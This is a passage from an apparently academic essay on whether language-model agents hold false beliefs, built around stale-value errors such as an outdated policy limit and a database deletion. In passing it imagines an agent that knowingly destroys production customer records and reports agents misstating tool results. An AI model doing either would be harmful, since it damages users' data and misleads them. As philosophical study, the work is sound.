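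The words "whatever they are" require more than the experiments have tested. In one run, Sonnet 5 approved a payment as though a policy limit were still 6,725.00, when it had dropped to 1,700.00. If it believed the old limit still applied, it should make other mistakes when it has other goals. For example, it should tell the customer that the policy would cover a 5,000.00 claim, minus the deductible, and leave the policy off a list of those with limits under 2,000.00. An agent that only had a habit of approving payments in a certain way would have no reason to make these mistakes. An experimenter would need to set each task in a separate copy of the run, because one task might prompt the agent to reopen the record.

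We also need to know something about an agent's goals to infer its beliefs from its behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that we can usually guess that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, but we have no comparable list for language models. The deletion in the database example is equally consistent with an agent that thinks the file names the test database and wants to clean it up, and with one that knows the file names production and wants to destroy customer records. Correction helps us tell these agents apart, because the destructive one would have no reason to hold back the script after reading that the file names production.

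The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that a belief is a pattern of dispositions, including dispositions to have conscious experiences. On his view, a system with only the behavioural and cognitive dispositions is a borderline case of believing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we could know that visiting aliens had beliefs while doubting that they were conscious. That seems right if the purpose of attributing beliefs is to explain what the aliens do. Even on Schwitzgebel's view, an agent with only the behavioural and cognitive dispositions could satisfy the weaker half of premise 5, that its state is close to a belief.

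### A stored sentence and its role

Representationalists hold that belief requires an inner state with the right content and the right role. Friedman and Duede describe the usual method as listing the functions typical of a belief and checking whether a candidate state performs them.

In some agents, the easiest candidate for a belief is a stored sentence. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the characters in Smallville, a simulated town. Each character has a "memory stream", a record of its observations in ordinary language, and its software passes important memories to a language model that plans the character's day. One character, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that for such an agent, believing *P* consists in having a sentence that states *P* in its memory stream.

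This proposal doesn't transfer easily to the database agent. When that agent rereads the configuration file, the harness adds the new contents to the context and leaves the old ones in place. If every statement in the context were a belief, an agent that had just corrected its error would believe both that the file names the test database and that it names production. The context may also contain abandoned plans and database names from other projects. What the agent takes to be true depends on how the model uses these sentences, so a representationalist has to examine the model's processing as well as the text. The evidence from that processing is still weak, since narrow edits to activations rarely changed how the agents on grids behaved.

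A representationalist might also attribute to the model something simpler than human belief. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) describe "F-belief", named after Fodor, which is an internal state that has content and plays the standard causal role of a belief. Human belief may involve more, such as self-awareness or emotion, but the researchers argue that F-belief is a real kind of mental state, so attributing it to a language model isn't just redefining "belief".

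*The Lower Bounds of Belief* (2026), which is about animals, also treats belief as a natural kind but stays closer to the human case. It requires that some of an animal's representations have a language-like structure, and that the animal form, store and update them much as people do. One of the human features it looks for is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having conflicting attitudes, which can distort how people revise their beliefs. By that standard, an agent that always revised its view smoothly might be a less clear case of a believer than a stubborn one. Grzankowski and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell which features of human belief are essential and which are incidental. Cognitive dissonance seems incidental, because a person who felt no discomfort on learning that a meeting had moved would still have believed that it was in the old room.

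### How much error an interpretation can bear

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, emphasise that very simple creatures could meet this condition. Dennett, quoted in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", though he holds that one can discern it only by adopting a certain strategy for making predictions.

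To avoid crediting thermometers with beliefs, Dennett requires that attributing beliefs to a system explain its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. The thermostat fails this test because its wiring diagram explains everything it does. The program that copied the database name into a variable also fails. Sonnet 5 does better, because the hypothesis that it took the limit to be 6,725.00 predicts its wrong payment to the cent and which new information would change that payment. Nobody could get those predictions from a description of the network without running it.

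An interpretation that attributes too much error, however, is worthless. In a blog post, Wilder observes that any behaviour makes sense if we attribute sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires. An interpreter therefore needs a standard, such as what a rational agent would believe in the circumstances. Davidson's standard is that the subject must be right about most things. David Lewis's version allows errors that we would have made with the same evidence and training.

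A stale value meets both standards easily. Anyone who had read the configuration file a few minutes earlier would think that it named the test database, and the agent is right about much else, including where the file is and what the developer wants. (Davidson would still deny that the agent had a belief unless it had the concept of belief.)

The household agents studied by Wang and colleagues are harder to interpret. Some had just been told that a knife was on the countertop, and then went looking for one. An interpreter can explain the search by attributing to the agent the belief that no knife is there, but nobody with that evidence should believe this. It may be better to say that the agent overlooked the information. Interpretationism therefore supports premise 5 more strongly for errors the agent couldn't have avoided than for errors that persist despite the evidence.

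Wilder also describes a more exact test, which he and a student applied to simple decisions about an unknown state of the world. An agent's belief *b* should contain all the information the agent has about the true state *s*, so once we know the belief, the true state should tell us nothing more about the action *a*:

P(*a* | *b*, *s*) = P(*a* | *b*).

Suppose an agent always says that there is a 50% chance that a file is locked, but leaves locked files alone much more often than unlocked ones. Its actions then reflect information missing from its stated belief, so the stated belief isn't what guides it. Wilder reports that strong language models come close to meeting such conditions. But a change the agent hasn't seen would make the test too easy, because no information about the change reaches the agent and the equation holds automatically, as it would for the program with the stored variable.

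### Four standards for belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a belief-like representation in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. Each is a matter of degree.

| Standard | Requirement | How it would apply to the database agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What researchers decode from the model is mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. | The decoded database name matches the file when nothing has changed. |
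| Coherence | The decoded beliefs are logically consistent and don't depend on wording. | "The file names the test database" and its negation come out with opposite truth values. |
| Uniformity | The same decoding method works across subjects. | A method that works for files also works for bookings and policy limits. |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output. | Altering the representation changes what the agent does with the script. |

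Herrmann and Levinstein argue that no single standard is enough. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to separate true from false statements using accuracy alone, and the probes did well on the original data. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected a feature that only correlated with truth in the original statements.

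The accuracy standard allows for some false beliefs, though it seems to conflict with an argument that starts from error, because it requires a representation to be mostly true to count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein want accuracy because true beliefs would help to explain why language models succeed. They don't require it on every subject, and they treat finding true beliefs as a first step, after which researchers could look for systematically false ones.

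An experimenter could train a probe to read the agent's beliefs on runs where a file stays the same, then apply it to new runs where the file sometimes changes without the agent seeing. Suppose the file changes in 20 of 100 new runs. A probe that read the agent's beliefs perfectly would match the file in only 80, because the agent could not have known about the change in the other 20. Counting those 20 mismatches as errors would penalise the probe for reading the agent correctly.

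For those 20 runs, it would make more sense to ask whether the decoded belief was reasonable. Herrmann and Levinstein considered using reasonableness instead of accuracy throughout, but rejected it as impractical because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should believe after reading much of the internet. This is much less difficult for one configuration file, because all the agent's evidence about the file is in its context.

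However, a probe trained on runs where nothing changes could learn any of three claims, because all are true together: "the file names the test database now", "the file named it when last read" and "the context contains that name". Herrmann and Levinstein raise a similar problem about truth, which on ordinary test questions coincides with properties such as being easy to verify online. To tell these claims apart, the training data would need cases where the agent can work out a current value that differs from the last one written, such as when it is told that a lock has been flipped.

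Uniformity is the least convincing of the four conditions for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic, and accept that a model could track the truth piecemeal. They also cite weak evidence that models represent truth differently even for closely related kinds of statement. If so, beliefs in language models might be hard to find, but they could still exist.

### Coding agents and borrowed goals

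Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They regard coding agents as striking new evidence on this question. These agents break an objective into smaller goals, work across many files, run tests and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to describe them as having beliefs about the code.

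Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for caution. The user sets the agent's goals, and each session starts without memories of earlier sessions. They cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current training produces shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt, so an agent's apparent goals may be a patchwork of these tendencies.

The points about goals and memory count more against lasting desires than against belief. A clerk who processes claims as instructed but doesn't care about insurance can still have a false belief about a policy limit. A person whose memories vanish every hour can have beliefs within the hour. Stalnaker's definition does refer to desires. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report Patrick Butlin's view that most language-model agents lack desires in the full sense because designers specify their goals. But a goal set by someone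 else seems able to fill the same role in the definition, as long as changing the goal changes what the agent does with the same information.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat, because a slight change in a question can make a language model behave very differently. An experimenter could test for this with stale values by wording the same task in ten ways and checking whether the agent relies on the old value each time. Some variation would be reasonable, since the wording of a task can give an agent a good reason to check again, as the insurance instructions did for Claude Opus 5.

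Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton that a state must be correctable to be a belief. According to Helton, you believe something only if you ought to revise it in the face of strong counter-evidence, and you can't be obliged to do something you're unable to do. Beliefs must therefore be revisable, which seems to exclude language models, since their weights don't change in use. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models learn from their context, and suggest that Helton's argument may allow for beliefs in a model's temporary activations, though not in its weights.

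If Helton is right, premise 3 is evidence for something that belief requires, but the thermostat with three sensors shows that this isn't enough for belief. Assumptions from training are an awkward case for her argument. Agents that assumed January was month 1 dropped the assumption after one relevant experience, but they would presumably make it again in a new conversation because their weights hadn't changed.

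### Deflationary explanations

Deflationists think it is a mistake to attribute any mental states to language models. Grzankowski and colleagues examine two of their strategies, one of which starts from the models' failures. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but only guesses on everyone else's, the tutor should doubt that the student understands arithmetic. Similarly, if a language model fails when a task changes slightly, it may lack the ability it seemed to have.

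This strategy is compatible with the argument from error, even though one treats errors as evidence against a mind and the other as evidence for one, because they concern different errors. If Sonnet 5 could calculate payments only when the claims had a familiar layout, that would suggest it didn't understand the calculation. But its actual mistakes came from applying the right formula to an outdated limit, so it was able to apply the formula. Grzankowski and colleagues add that even odd failures can have narrow causes. Language models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive words in chunks rather than letters. Similarly, people who know the story of Noah often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark.

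The other strategy appeals to how language models arose or how they work, for example that they "just predict the next token". Grzankowski and colleagues reply that such facts undermine an explanation in terms of belief only if they provide a better, competing explanation. Next-token prediction is compatible with Sonnet 5 approving either 3,856.18 or the correct 1,700.00, so it doesn't explain why the model chose one over the other. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from a model's training objective that all it does is predict tokens.

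More specific deflationary explanations compete with the explanation that the agent has a false belief. For example, the hypothesis that an agent copies the last value in its context predicts particular outputs, so experiments can refute it. A deflationist is therefore more likely to succeed by explaining individual errors through copying, habit or deference than by appealing to the nature of language models in general.

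Goddu, Noë and Thompson object in *LLMs don't know anything* that language models are models, not agents. This objection is weaker when a harness lets the model delete records and revise its plans, although someone could still doubt that the resulting system acts in the full sense. Fictionalists hold that talk of a system's beliefs is a useful pretence. Interpretationists would say that if such talk explains the system's behaviour this well, it is true. Representationalists can disagree, because on their view the talk is false if no inner state plays the role of the belief.

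At the other extreme, Millière and Buckner describe Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's argument that language models do answer questions, and that answering presupposes beliefs and intentions. The experiments on failed tools count against applying this argument to particular answers, because Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes stated an account balance apparently without a settled belief that the tool had supplied it. Cappelen and Dever could reply that answering presupposes some beliefs, but not belief in the answer. The model would then have beliefs, but we would still need other evidence to tell which of its errors were false beliefs.

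### Whose belief it would be

If the database agent has a false belief, it isn't clear what the believer is. Wilder asks whether it is the language model, the model with a particular prompt, or the model with a whole conversation history. Two copies of one model can run at the same time, and one may have read "test" in the file while the other read "production". If the model itself were the believer, it would have contradictory beliefs about the file, even though neither copy made a reasoning error.

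Treating each conversation as a separate believer avoids this. In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Simon Goldstein says that he and Harvey Lederman assign beliefs and desires to individual agents, with roughly one agent per conversation. *tools agents and sycophantic things* also treats each conversation separately, but only as a practical way to predict the system, without assuming that the system has a mind. An assumption from training, such as that January is month 1, recurs across conversations, so it more plausibly belongs to the model than to any one conversation.

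The boundary of a conversation can be unclear too. Suppose the developer switches to a different model after the agent has read the configuration file, and the harness gives the new model the same context. The new model will probably run the script as well. Either the same belief has survived the change of model, or a new believer has acquired the same false belief from the record. Notes left for later sessions raise a similar question. In *Experience Rot*, agents used such notes to pass on outdated field names.

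In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address as automatically as other people recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks, because the notebook plays the role that memory plays for others. An agent's context plays this role even more directly, because the model receives all of it at every step and doesn't have to look anything up.

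But Otto's notebook contains a claim about where the museum is, which becomes false if the museum moves. The agent's context is more like a diary, and its entries remain true after the colleague's edit. The error is in how the model uses those entries, so the false belief, if there is one, belongs to the model working from that context rather than to either alone.

What counts as self-correction depends on whether the believer includes the harness as well as the model. In the experiments by Mansoor and colleagues, software around the tools prevented many duplicate messages by checking whether the first one had gone out, and the model never saw the result of the check. If the believer includes that software, the system corrected itself, though only in the way the thermostat with three sensors does, but if the believer is just the model working from its context, it corrected nothing. The narrower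 choice seems better for testing premise 5, because otherwise a programmer could make an agent look more like a believer by adding a fixed check that the model never uses in its reasoning.
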